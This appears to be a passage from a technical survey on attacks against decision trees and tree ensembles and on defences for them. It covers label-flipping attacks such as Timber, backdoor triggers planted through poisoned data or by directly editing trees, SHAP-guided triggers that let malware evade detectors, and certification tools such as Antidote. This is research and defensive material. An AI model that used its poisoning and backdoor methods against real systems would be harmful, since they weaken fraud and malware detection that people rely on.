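With five groups, the guarantee covers an attacker who changes two features, but accuracy on the spam data fell from 91% to 72%. On the wine data, it fell to 71%, below the 73% achievable by always predicting the same class. Random feature subsets, an older method without this guarantee, did about as well as five groups.

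Using more groups than the attacker's strength requires helped when the attacker changed two features, because a larger majority of the trees was unaffected. With seven groups and one changed feature, for example, five correct votes are enough instead of seven. But the data must have enough informative features for every group. The wine data has only 13 features, so with 11 groups most trees see just one.

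*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) shows the same trade-off using a separate boosted ensemble for each group of features. On housing data with 352 features, accuracy fell from 92.7% with one group to 76.1% with 21 and 55.3% with 51. The median number of features that an attacker could change without altering a correct prediction rose from 0 to 4, then fell to 1 because the individual ensembles had become too inaccurate. Splitting the features also limits some poisoning attacks, since altering a feature in the training data affects only the ensemble that uses it. Splitting the training records instead of the features is a separate defence against poisoning.

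Feature partitioning also makes it easier to certify individual predictions. For each feature, the method of Calzavara and colleagues counts the correct trees that test this feature on the record's path. It then assumes that the attacker picks the b features with the highest counts and flips the vote of every tree counted for them. If a majority would still be right, the prediction is safe. On breast cancer data with the features split into 11 groups, this quick count certified 89.2% accuracy against two changed features, while the true accuracy under such attacks was 90.0%. With three groups, it certified nothing, although the true accuracy was 67.0%.

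### Switching to another tree after an attack

Many trees can be almost equally accurate on the same data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggest keeping such trees in reserve. The Rashomon set contains every model whose penalised training loss is within a small tolerance of the best. An operator who discovers an attack on the tree in use can switch to another tree from the set without retraining.

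This works only if the new tree makes different predictions on the altered records. Let E(f) be the share of these records that tree f gets wrong, and H(f, g) the share on which trees f and g disagree. Then

|E(f) − E(g)| ≤ H(f, g)

If the attacked tree gets 60% of the altered records wrong, a replacement that gets 20% wrong must disagree with it on at least 40% of them. Disagreement doesn't guarantee fewer errors, though, because the replacement may be wrong where the attacked tree was right.

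To test this, Hsu and colleagues generated evasions of the best tree and ran the other trees in the set on them. Trees whose predictions on the original data differed more from those of the best tree were generally more accurate on the evasions. But the test doesn't measure how well these trees would withstand attacks aimed at them, which an attacker who notices the switch could generate.

Attackers could also target several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues argue that this requires a lot of computation and that a single input that evades all the trees may not exist. They report that switching remained feasible in their tests of such attacks. The computation required may offer little protection with only a few small trees, since five trees with eight leaves each have at most 32,768 leaf combinations.

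Publishing many of these trees, for example to satisfy a regulator, can reveal the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained Rashomon sets on samples of 100 records, then ran DRAFT, a program that reconstructs the training data of a random forest, on up to 200 of the trees. The reconstruction was more accurate when the published trees differed more from each other, so the same differences that make switching useful also expose more of the data.

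They measured this trade-off by publishing increasing numbers of trees and recording the reconstruction error and the best published tree's accuracy on the evasions. Both the leakage and this accuracy increased. However, the operator would still have to find the best tree during an attack.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish this leakage from revealing whether someone was in the training data. They prove that when K of n records change, every tree stays in the Rashomon set if the tolerance grows by 2K/n, so one person has little influence on the set when the dataset is large. With 100 records, though, a single change can require 2 percentage points of extra tolerance, which is as much as some Rashomon sets allow in total. An accurate reconstruction can also reveal who was in the data. They therefore suggest keeping a varied set of trees internally and publishing only a few.

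## Flipping training labels to degrade a tree

An attacker who flips labels changes training records, and changing one record is sometimes enough to produce a different tree. *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* (Hara and Yoshida, 2023) shows a greedy tree whose boundaries shift when one data point is removed. The paper explains this with two candidate splits that classify 90 and 89 records correctly, so the algorithm picks the first. If removing a few records changes those counts to 85 and 86, it picks the second. When the changed split is near the root, different records reach the nodes below it, and every later split may change too.

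Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, attribute the instability of tree training to the Rashomon effect, in which many different trees predict about equally well. A slight change in the data can then make a different one the best. Hsu and colleagues wanted to use this same abundance of good trees as a defence.

Changing a tree does not necessarily make it worse. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), trees grown from slightly different samples perform equally well if the samples are large enough, but their performance can vary a lot when the samples are small. An attacker therefore has to find flips that lower the tree's accuracy.

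More stable learners exist, but they address accidental changes. Bertsimas and Digalakis pick the most stable trees from a collection. Across six medical datasets, this made the trees 38% more stable on average and reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. Hara and Yoshida choose each split at random, with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score). With λ = 0.1, the two splits above have probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5% before the change, and 47.5% and 52.5% after it, so the learner behaves almost the same way. Hara and Yoshida's measure of stability averages over randomly removed records, whereas an attacker would pick the most harmful ones.

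### Too many combinations to try

An attacker who can flip 10 labels among 1,000 records has about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations to choose from. Testing them all would take more than eight billion years, even at a million trees per second.

A greedy attack chooses one flip per round. It tries flipping each record's label in turn, trains a new tree each time, and keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most. With n records and k flips, this takes n × k trees, or 2.5 million for 5,000 records and 500 flips. To train fewer trees, the attacker can end each round at the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. If each round then tests a tenth of the records on average, the total falls to 250,000 trees.

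Timber, the attack by Calzavara and colleagues, follows the same greedy strategy and finds the same flips. It saves time by retraining only the part of the tree that a flip can affect.

### Which flips can change a split

Take the earlier split of eleven records, with four positives and one negative on the left, and two positives and four negatives on the right. Its information gain is 0.165, which Calzavara and colleagues round down to 0.16. Only the counts matter, so the attacker has just four different flips:

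| Label flipped | Left side afterwards | Right side afterwards | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the left | 3 positive, 2 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.05 |
| Negative on the left | 5 positive, 0 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative | 0.44 |
| Positive on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 5 negative | 0.31 |
| Negative on the right | 4 positive, 1 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative | 0.07 |

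Two of the flips make the groups purer, which raises the split's gain. A flip also changes the gains of the other candidate splits, and the node's test changes only if one of them ends up with a higher gain than the current split.

Suppose that there is one rival. It sends five positives and two negatives to the left, and one positive and three negatives to the right, for a gain of 0.15. The effect of a flip now depends on where the record lies in both splits:

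| Records | Side in best split | Side in rival split | Best split's gain after one flip | Rival's gain after one flip | Does the test change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positives | left | left | 0.05 | 0.07 | yes |
| 1 positive | left | right | 0.05 | 0.44 | yes |
| 2 positives | right | left | 0.31 | 0.07 | no |
| 1 negative | left | left | 0.44 | 0.27 | no |
| 1 negative | right | left | 0.07 | 0.27 | yes |
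| 3 negatives | right | right | 0.07 | 0.03 | no |

Timber calls a record stable at a node if flipping its label leaves the node's test unchanged. Here six of the eleven records are stable. One flip barely changes the gains at a node with thousands of records, so most records are stable near the root and fewer are further down.

Finding the stable records adds little work. The training algorithm already computes the gain of every candidate split, and Timber computes up to four more gains from the same counts without going through the data again.

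### Retraining one branch

With the stable records marked at every node, each round of the attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a record, flip its label, and follow its path down from the root.
2. Stop at the first node where the record is not stable. If it is stable all the way down, stop at the leaf.
3. Retrain the tree from that node down, keep the rest, and measure the accuracy.
4. Restore the label and repeat for the other records.
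5. Make the flip that lowered accuracy most permanent, then train and mark the tree again.

Suppose 1,000 records reach the root and 400 of them go to its left child. If a record is stable at the root but not at that child, Timber retrains only the left branch, using its 400 records.

If no flip lowers accuracy, Timber makes the one that raises it least. That flip helps the defender at first, but it may change the tree so that later flips do more harm.

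A faster variant, TES, ends each round at the first harmful flip. It scores each record by the share of the training data at the node where retraining would start. The record in the example scores 0.4. TES tries the records with the lowest scores first because they take the least computation to test.

Both versions also work on random forests, whose trees grow independently. The attacker marks the stable records in each tree, averages each record's scores across the trees, and retrains the affected branch of every tree after a flip. The attacker then measures the whole forest's accuracy, since a flip that greatly reduces one tree's accuracy may not change the forest's vote.

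### What happened when 10% of the labels changed

Calzavara and colleagues attacked forests of 7 to 15 trees on four datasets. Each tree learned from all the training records instead of a random sample. The white-box attacker flipped up to 10% of the training labels, always from positive to negative. Calzavara and colleagues consider 10% the most that a realistic attacker could flip.

These are the results on the test data at the full 10%:

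| Dataset | Records | F1 before | F1, Timber | F1, TES | Accuracy before | Accuracy, Timber | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| Wine | 6,497 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 99% | 86% | 75% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 94% | 81% | 61% |
| Breast-Cancer | 569 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 96% | 71% | 63% |

F1 falls the most on Musk2 but accuracy falls the least, because only 15% of the dataset's records are positive. An F1 score of 0.39 at 88% accuracy means the forest recognised only about a quarter of the positives. Someone who monitored accuracy alone could easily underestimate the damage.

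Musk2 was also easy to attack because its positive class is small. Flipping 10% of all its labels relabels about two thirds of the positives, which would hurt almost any learner. Calzavara and colleagues compared Timber with two black-box attacks that don't use knowledge of how trees work. Entropy picks records by an entropy-based score, while K-Medoids divides them into two clusters and picks by distance. On Musk2, Entropy brought F1 down to 0.49, so most of the damage there did not depend on knowing the tree. Timber and TES did better than both black-box attacks on all four datasets. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left them out of the comparison because they had so little effect.

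TES beat Timber on Musk2 even though it examines fewer flips. Choosing the most harmful flip in one round can leave the attacker worse off later, so neither attack finds the best set of flips, and the true worst case may be lower than any figure in the table. Two general-purpose defences recovered nearly all of the lost F1 on Breast-Cancer, but only part of it on the other datasets.

The two black-box attacks finished within seconds. The others took much longer, even on 16 processor threads:

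| Dataset | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

The time saved depends on how far down the tree the flips take effect. During the TES attack on Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60% of the records had an average score below 0.5, so retraining usually involved less than half the data. On Wine, fewer than 30% of the records scored that low, and the attack was only slightly faster than plain greedy search. On the tiny Breast-Cancer dataset, marking the stable records took Timber more time than it saved.

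These forests are small. Many people train hundreds of trees on random samples of the data, which would make the attack slower and might also weaken it, but the experiments don't show by how much.

### Why random flips do so much less

Random flips affect all the candidate splits in a similar way. Suppose that every label flips with the same probability η, below one half. This multiplies the Gini gain of every split by

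(1 − 2η)²

when the sample is very large. At η = 20%, a gain of 0.108 becomes 0.039 and a gain of 0.090 becomes 0.032, so the first split still wins. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves that the best split stays the same for Gini impurity. For entropy the result does not hold exactly, although entropy is still fairly robust. In a small sample, chance can reverse the order of two close splits under either measure.

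Experiments disagree on how well random forests withstand flipped labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 5% to 20% of the labels on MNIST reduced a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, while logistic regression lost 7 points at 20%. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), however, a forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. The forest was the most accurate of the older models before the attack, but a support vector machine withstood the flips better. The two studies used different data, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of robustness on another, and neither study tested flips chosen to exploit the trees.

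### Boosted trees and the cascade

Timber's shortcut does not work for boosting, where each tree learns from the errors of the trees before it. A flipped label changes the value of a leaf in the first tree. This changes the ensemble's output for every record in that leaf, and therefore the errors the second tree learns from. The second tree then spreads the changes to more records. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the cascade effect. An attacker can't retrain only one branch, because the later trees may all be different.

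This makes the search for harmful flips slower, but it doesn't make boosted trees safe from the flips themselves. Brophy and colleagues studied how much each training record influences a prediction, and one of their tests was in effect a poisoning attack. Their method, BoostIn, assumes that every split stays where it is. It avoids the cascade by considering, in each tree, only the change in the leaf that contains the training record, and ignoring the knock-on changes in other leaves. It estimates the influence of training record i on record e by adding up, over all trees in which the two share a leaf,

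(effect of i on the leaf's value) × (effect of the leaf's value on the loss for e)

with the sign chosen so that a record that lowers the loss has a positive influence. This requires only one trained model.

Brophy and colleagues set aside a tenth of the test records and added up each training record's influence on them. They flipped the labels of the most helpful training records in steps of 5%, up to half the training data, and retrained the model after each step. For datasets with numerical targets or more than two classes, they replaced the labels with random values. Across 22 datasets and four boosting libraries, BoostIn raised the loss on the remaining test records more than the other methods did. A simpler method that looks for records in the same leaves lowered accuracy about as much as BoostIn. The experiment did not include Timber, and it went far beyond changing 10% of the labels,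 so the two attacks are hard to compare.

The study also gives reason to doubt greedy selection. Brophy and colleagues measured the exact effect of removing each record by retraining without it, which reliably found the single most influential record for a prediction. But removing the top two records had less effect on average than removing only the first, because the second removal often undid the effect of the first. Ranking the records again after every removal, as Timber does after every flip, helped a lot. Even with this re-ranking, methods that ignored changes to the splits eventually chose more harmful groups. Timber may have less of this problem because it measures accuracy over many records instead of the loss on one, but stronger sets of flips than the ones it finds could well exist.

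Calzavara and colleagues left extending Timber to boosting for future work, and later studies of boosted models took other approaches. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data of a boosted malware detector with files made to evade detection, so the attacker controlled the features as well as the labels. With one of the generators used to make these files, altered malware harmed the detector more than altered harmless files did. Lopez-Rincon and colleagues evolved whole synthetic datasets on which XGBoost fails, without altering existing labels.

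### A proof that trees tolerate malicious noise

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, proved a noise-tolerance result that seems to contradict Timber's success. It covers ID3, C4.5, CART and similar algorithms, and allows for an attacker stronger than a label flipper. Under this kind of attack, known as "nasty noise", the attacker sees the whole training sample and can replace a share η of the records with anything, features included.

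The theorem assumes that a useful split always exists. For every group of records that the tree's tests can produce, some test h must satisfy

|Cov(h(x), y)| ≥ γ · Var(y)

on the clean data, for a fixed γ above zero. This means that the shares of positives and negatives that pass the test differ by at least γ. In the split with eleven records, the shares going left are 4/6 and 1/5, so the difference is 0.47.

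Under this assumption, the tree reaches an error of at most ε on clean data if

η ≤ c · ε · γ

where c is a constant, and if the tree may grow to a size of the order of exp(1/(γ²ε²)). The learner must always split the leaf that offers the largest total reduction in impurity, and it needs enough data to estimate the gains well.

The proof, for Gini impurity scaled so that an even mix scores 1, has four steps:

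1. A split lowers the impurity of its group by at least 16 times the squared covariance between the test and the label.
2. If the attacker has corrupted a share η_ℓ of a leaf, the covariance changes by at most 2η_ℓ and the variance of the labels by at most η_ℓ. Some test therefore still has a covariance of at least γ · Var(y) − 3η_ℓ.
3. As long as the tree's error on the poisoned data is at least 12η/γ + ε, one of its s leaves offers a split that lowers the total impurity by at least 4γ²ε²/s.
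4. The total impurity starts at no more than 1, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The error must therefore fall below that level at some point.

The error on clean data is then at most η + 12η/γ + ε. If 0.1% of the records are corrupted (η = 0.001), γ = 0.2 and ε = 5%, this bound is 11.1%.

Blanc and colleagues also showed that no guarantee could hold with much more noise. They constructed data in which the label depends on only k of d yes-or-no features, each weakly correlated with the label. The attacker adds records in which all k features disagree with the label, until the correlations cancel out. If each feature originally agrees with the label 51% of the time, the added records need to make up only about 2% of the data. Every split then has a gain of zero, and the learner may split on the d − k irrelevant features. With d = 100 and k = 20, it could need about 2⁸⁰ leaves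 before it makes progress.

### How both results can be true

The theorem only limits the damage in proportion to the noise. Timber flipped 10% of the labels and lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, or 0.8 to 2.5 points for each percent of labels flipped. The bound in the proof allows at least 13 points for each percent, even for γ = 1, when a single test separates the classes perfectly. At 10% noise, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The constants are probably loose, but the counterexample shows that the tolerable noise does shrink with γ and ε.

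The trees also differ greatly in size. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 5%, the proof may require e²⁵⁰⁰ splits, a number with more than a thousand digits. A real tree may reach a low error with far fewer splits, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The trees in Timber's forests had at most 20 levels and were trained on a few thousand records, so a few flips could determine the label of a small leaf.

Real data may not satisfy the assumption about useful splits either. In the square with alternating quarters, no first split separates the classes at all, so γ is zero. Blanc and colleagues proved that the assumption holds for one family of problems, in which the features are independent yes-or-no values and switching a feature from no to yes never turns a positive label negative. In this family, γ is at least 1/log s if a tree with s leaves describes the labels.

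The theorem applies to single trees, so it does not cover the forests in Timber's experiments. Blanc and colleagues name random forests and XGBoost as the natural next step for such guarantees.

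## Planting backdoors in tree ensembles

Timber's label flips lower a model's accuracy on ordinary records, so a developer can notice the damage by testing the model on clean data. A backdoor can pass this test because it mainly affects inputs that contain the attacker's pattern, called the trigger. Researchers therefore measure both accuracy on clean test data and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label.

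### How a rare value gets its own branch

Suppose that a bank trains a tree on 100 payments. The 50 valid ones come from cards seen in at most 2 cities, and the 50 fraudulent ones from cards seen in more than 2. Each payment has a note to the recipient, and none of the notes is longer than 60 characters. The attacker adds five payments from cards seen in more than 2 cities, each with a 90-character note and the label "valid". The training algorithm then finds these reductions in Gini impurity:

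| Records at the node | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 (50 fraud, 55 valid) | more than 2 cities | 0.412 |
| All 105 (50 fraud, 55 valid) | note longer than 60 characters | 0.023 |
| The 55 with more than 2 cities (50 fraud, 5 valid) | note longer than 60 characters | 0.165 |

The poison is too rare to change the first test, which still checks the number of cities. Without the poison, the group with more than 2 cities would contain only fraud, and the tree would stop growing there. Now the group also contains five payments labelled valid, and the length of the note separates them perfectly from the fraud, so the tree adds that test. A thief then only has to write a long note for a fraudulent payment to be classified as valid. The tree still classifies all 100 original payments correctly, and test data without long notes cannot reveal the new branch.

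Limits on the tree's growth can prevent this. If every leaf had to hold at least ten records, for example, the five poisoned payments could not get their own leaf. In a random forest, the feature with the rare value must also be among those randomly considered at a split, so a trigger that covers several features is more likely to work.

### The same forest under flips and backdoors

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* found that random label flips barely harmed a random forest on MNIST, and also tested backdoors on that forest. As the trigger, the attacker added a white square of nine pixels to the corner of images, then relabelled those images as class 0. The forest had 100 trees and was trained on 8,000 images. Before any attack, its accuracy was 94.8% on MNIST and 84.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

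| Dataset | Share poisoned | Accuracy after random flips | Accuracy after backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Digits | 20% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Clothing | 5% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 99.2% |
| Clothing | 20% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 100% |

Resistance to random flips thus did not protect against a backdoor. The corner of a digit image is almost always black, so white pixels there are as distinctive as the long notes. The size of the square also helps the attacker. If a forest considers 28 randomly chosen pixels at each split, there is about a 28% chance that they include at least one of the square's nine pixels, compared with 3.6% for a single pixel.

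Even 5% is a large share for an outsider to contribute, but boosted trees can learn a backdoor from less. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned 1% of the training data on five tabular datasets and achieved success rates of 93.6% to 100% against XGBoost, with almost no change in clean accuracy. They designed the trigger using a neural network's gradients and transferred it to XGBoost. This design step may have been unnecessary, because a much simpler trigger with randomly chosen values did slightly better on two datasets. With 2% of the data poisoned, it succeeded on 99.98% of inputs for the census data, compared with 99.5% for the designed trigger, and it also had a small advantage on a bank marketing dataset.

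### Backdoors with correct labels

In all these attacks, the poisoned records had false labels. Suppose the attacker could add only payments that the bank itself would label valid, from cards seen in at most 2 cities. The first test would send them to the group of valid payments, whatever their notes contained, and the tree would never test the length of the note. A clean-label backdoor can work only if the trigger's features help separate harmful from harmless records at nodes where the two are still mixed.

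*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) studied how an attacker might find features to use in a backdoor trigger. Security companies often train malware detectors on files that anyone can submit, and several antivirus programs supply the labels. An attacker can therefore submit harmless programs that contain the trigger. If the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, the attacker can later add it to malware to evade detection.

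The attack used SHAP, a method for explaining predictions, to choose the trigger. SHAP divides a model's score for one file among the file's features. Features with positive values pushed the score towards "malware", and those with negative values pushed it towards "harmless". Adding up the sizes of these values over many files shows which features influence the model most.

Severi and colleagues tried two main approaches. One combined influential features with values that were only weakly associated with either class, so that a small amount of poison could link those values to the class the attacker wanted. The other used combinations of values already found together in harmless programs, which made the poisoned files harder to spot.

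The main target was a detector with 100 boosted trees, built with the software library LightGBM. It learned from 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 features. The table shows how much triggered malware the poisoned detector still recognised, counting only malware that a clean detector would have caught:

| Share of training data poisoned | Influential features, 8 in trigger | Influential features, 16 in trigger | Blended trigger, 8 features | Blended trigger, 16 features |
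|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 30.9% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 37.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 23.7% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 17.8% | 0.03% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 98.6% throughout, and the false positive rate rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. An attacker without access to the detector could also design a trigger on a neural network and transfer it to the boosted trees.

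These attackers could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs, which is often impossible in a working file. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could reliably alter. When an attacker who could only query the detector used triggers limited to these features and poisoned 1% of the data, the detector caught an average of 44.6% of triggered malware. The alterations also often failed or broke the malware. Of 100 malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before the trigger for the boosted detector was added, and only 47 did afterward. All the harmless programs that were successfully altered remained harmless, so they would have kept their labels.

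The attack also worked on a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, the forest recognised only 21% of malicious files containing the trigger on average. Results varied widely when less of the data was poisoned.

### Looking for poisoned files before training

Severi and colleagues tried three ways to remove the poison, each using only the 32 most important features. Spectral signatures look for files that stand out along the main direction of variation in the data. Density clustering looks for tight groups of similar files, and an isolation forest looks for files that random splits can quickly separate from the rest. Each attack used 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 alterable features:

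| Defence | Influential features: poison removed | Influential features: malware recognised | Blended trigger: poison removed | Blended trigger: malware recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | 0 | 83% |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 67% | 328 | 79% |
| Density clustering | 3,372 | 71% | 1,607 | 84% |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 99% | 204 | 84% |

The isolation forest removed all the poison from the first attack but almost none from the second. With all 2,351 features instead of 32, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. However, the blended trigger that escaped the isolation forest was much weaker under these restrictions, since the malware detector still recognised 83% of the malware without any defence.

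A later defence worked against both kinds of trigger. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) first use the most important features to group the files labelled harmless. They assume that the largest group is clean, train a model on it and the malware, and then add the other groups in stages. If the model's loss on a group falls unusually sharply after they add it to the training data, the model may have learned a trigger, so they remove that group.

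With 4% of the data poisoned, this reduced the success rate against LightGBM from 98.7% to 7.0% for triggers built from influential features, and from 49.0% to 1.5% for blended ones. The isolation forest had let through only about 1% of the malware with the first kind of trigger, though it faced a weaker attack. The false positive rate was 2.0% to 2.4%, which may be too high for a security product that scans many harmless files. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt by including unimportant features in the trigger. The poisoned files would then be less likely to form a group, though the backdoor would probably be weaker.

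### Writing a hidden rule into a finished forest

Someone who supplies a finished model can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe the trigger as a rule that predicts a certain label if certain features lie within certain ranges. They embed this rule by editing the trees directly.

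Suppose that the rule should make the bank's tree accept any payment with a note of exactly 37 characters. The supplier can insert two tests above the "fraud" leaf:

- If the note has at most 36 characters, continue as before.
- Otherwise, if it has at most 37 characters, predict "valid".
- Otherwise, continue as before.

This makes the tree at most two levels deeper. In a forest that decides by majority vote, the supplier must edit only a bare majority of the trees, such as 101 out of 200. Each edited tree can check a single feature of a longer rule. For example, in a forest of five trees, three might each check a different feature. A payment that matches one feature by chance changes at most one vote, while a payment that matches all three gets a majority for "valid".

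On six datasets, the edited forests gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input, and their accuracy on clean inputs changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues achieved the same success by adding triggered records and retraining individual trees until each had learned its part of the rule. This second method also requires control over training, because it inserts the records after each tree has received its random sample, so the result does not show what an outsider who only contributes data could achieve.

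Backdoors mostly survived pruning in the experiments. Pruning removes branches that do not improve accuracy on clean validation data, so it would remove the added branch in the example with the long notes. After pruning, however, directly edited forests still applied the rule to every triggered input, and forests with added records did so for 89% to 100% of them. The direct edits often sit above useful parts of a tree, so pruning them away would reduce accuracy.

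Triggered inputs are easier to detect when they arrive. Huang and colleagues compared each input's paths through the trees with those of clean training records, much as the leaf-combination detector does for evasions. This method separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones very well, but it requires access to the whole model and clean training data.

Recovering the rule itself is harder. Huang and colleagues proved that their version of the task is NP-complete, whereas embedding a rule takes only polynomial time. To recover rules, they used an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. For a 200-tree forest trained on MNIST, editing in the rule took about 31 minutes and recovering it took 8.7 hours. The solver recovered directly edited rules almost exactly, sometimes with one unnecessary feature. It did less well on rules learned from added records.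 On breast cancer data, the recovered rule triggered the backdoor only 52% of the time. The defender also had a large advantage in the test, because half of the 100 inputs used for the search already contained the trigger.

### Checking the labels

A defender can also look for training records whose labels seem wrong. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. They used a neural network that classifies photographs and did not test any trees. With 3% of the labels changed, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points.

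One check compared each photograph's label with those of the most similar photographs. Using the poisoned network to measure similarity gave a ROC AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. Using a separate network trained without these labels raised it to 0.967. The poisoned network had learned to represent the mislabelled photographs as similar to their false class, which hid the errors from the check.

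The bank's tree has the same weakness. It puts the five poisoned payments in a leaf of their own, where all the labels agree, so comparing records within leaves doesn't expose them. Comparing payments by number of cities instead places the five among 50 frauds, which makes their labels look suspicious.

Dey and Islam also found that a better detection score did not guarantee a safer model. An established method for finding wrong labels had a higher ROC AUC than their preferred check on two of four pairs of classes, but after retraining, the attack succeeded more than twice as often as it did with their check. This is a reason to judge a defence for trees by retraining the ensemble and testing it with triggered inputs, although a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test.

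FLIP chooses labels that steer a neural network through many small training steps, so it does not transfer directly to trees. A tree places thresholds only between values that occur in its training data. An attacker who can change only labels would therefore need a trigger that some records already contain. If five of the bank's real frauds had 90-character notes, relabelling them as valid would create a similar branch.

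Label checks offer little protection against the clean-label attacks on malware detectors, because the poisoned programs really are harmless and their labels are correct.

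## Proving that a prediction survives poisoned training data

A bank that can't tell which of its training records are malicious may still be able to prove that they didn't change a particular prediction. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents Antidote, a tool that does this for single decision trees. Antidote checks whether the prediction would be the same without the malicious records, whichever records those are.

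### Every training set that might have been clean

The threat model, n-poisoning, assumes that an attacker may have added up to n of the records in the training set T. Nobody knows which ones, or whether there are any. The clean data could therefore be any set in

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}

A prediction is robust to n-poisoning if the input gets the same label after training on any set made by removing at most n records from the training set T. If the attacker added no more than n records, the clean data is one of these sets, so a robust prediction is the one that the clean data would have produced. It may still be wrong, because a model trained on clean data can also make mistakes.

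The definition allows the attacker's added examples to have any features and any labels, correct or false, so it also covers clean-label attacks.

For example, without the five poisoned payments, the bank's tree would recognise a fraudulent payment with a 90-character note. The poisoned tree's prediction of "valid" is therefore not robust to 5-poisoning, and a sound checker cannot certify it. The bank could send payments without certified predictions to a person for review, even if it doesn't know what the trigger is.

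The obvious way to check a prediction is to retrain the tree on every possible clean set. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 records with a single feature x. The records at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white. The records at 0 and 4 are black, and so are four others with values above 10. If the tree is limited to one test, the best is x ≤ 10, which sends seven white and two black records to the left and four black ones to the right. An input at 5 goes left, so the tree predicts white.

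Suppose that up to two of the 13 records are malicious. There is one training set with nothing removed, 13 with one record removed and 78 with two removed, so the check requires

1 + 13 + 78 = 92 trees

This is easy for 13 records. With 1,000 records and n = 10, there are about 10²³ sets.

### Training on all the sets at once

Antidote instead runs the training algorithm on the pair (T, n), a compact description of every set in Δₙ(T). It uses abstract interpretation, which Silva also uses to follow a whole box of inputs through a trained ensemble. Tree training depends on how many records of each class fall on each side of a split, and Antidote can compute bounds on these counts from the pair alone.

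Antidote also avoids building the whole tree. An input follows only one path, so the tool trains only the nodes on that path:

1. For every candidate split, compute the range of scores that it could have on the possible training sets.
2. Keep every split that might be the best one.
3. For each of these splits, keep the records on the input's side and discard the others. Up to n of the remaining records may still be malicious.
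4. Repeat until the path reaches its maximum depth or the records all have the same label.
5. Compute the range of possible shares for each class. If one class's lowest share exceeds the highest share of every other class, the prediction is proved.

*Beautiful Symbolic Abstractions for Safe and Secure Machine Learning*, a commentary on the work, calls this separate treatment of each test input a key idea because it scales better than describing all possible trees without reference to an input. However, Antidote has to start again for every new input.

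The left branch of the example contains seven white and two black records, and up to two may be malicious. Removing two white records leaves five white ones out of seven. Removing the two black ones leaves only white. The share of white records therefore lies between 5/7 and 1, and the share of black ones between 0 and 2/7. The prediction is white in every case, provided the tree always splits at 10.

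Drews and colleagues give a simpler, less exact formula for this step. It divides the smallest possible number of white records by the largest possible group size, which gives a lower limit of 5/9. No training set has a white share that low, since removing white records also shrinks the group. The method is still sound with this wider interval, but some proofs fail because of it.

### Splits that might be the best

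Antidote scores a split by the Gini impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

score = |T_left| · Gini(T_left) + |T_right| · Gini(T_right)

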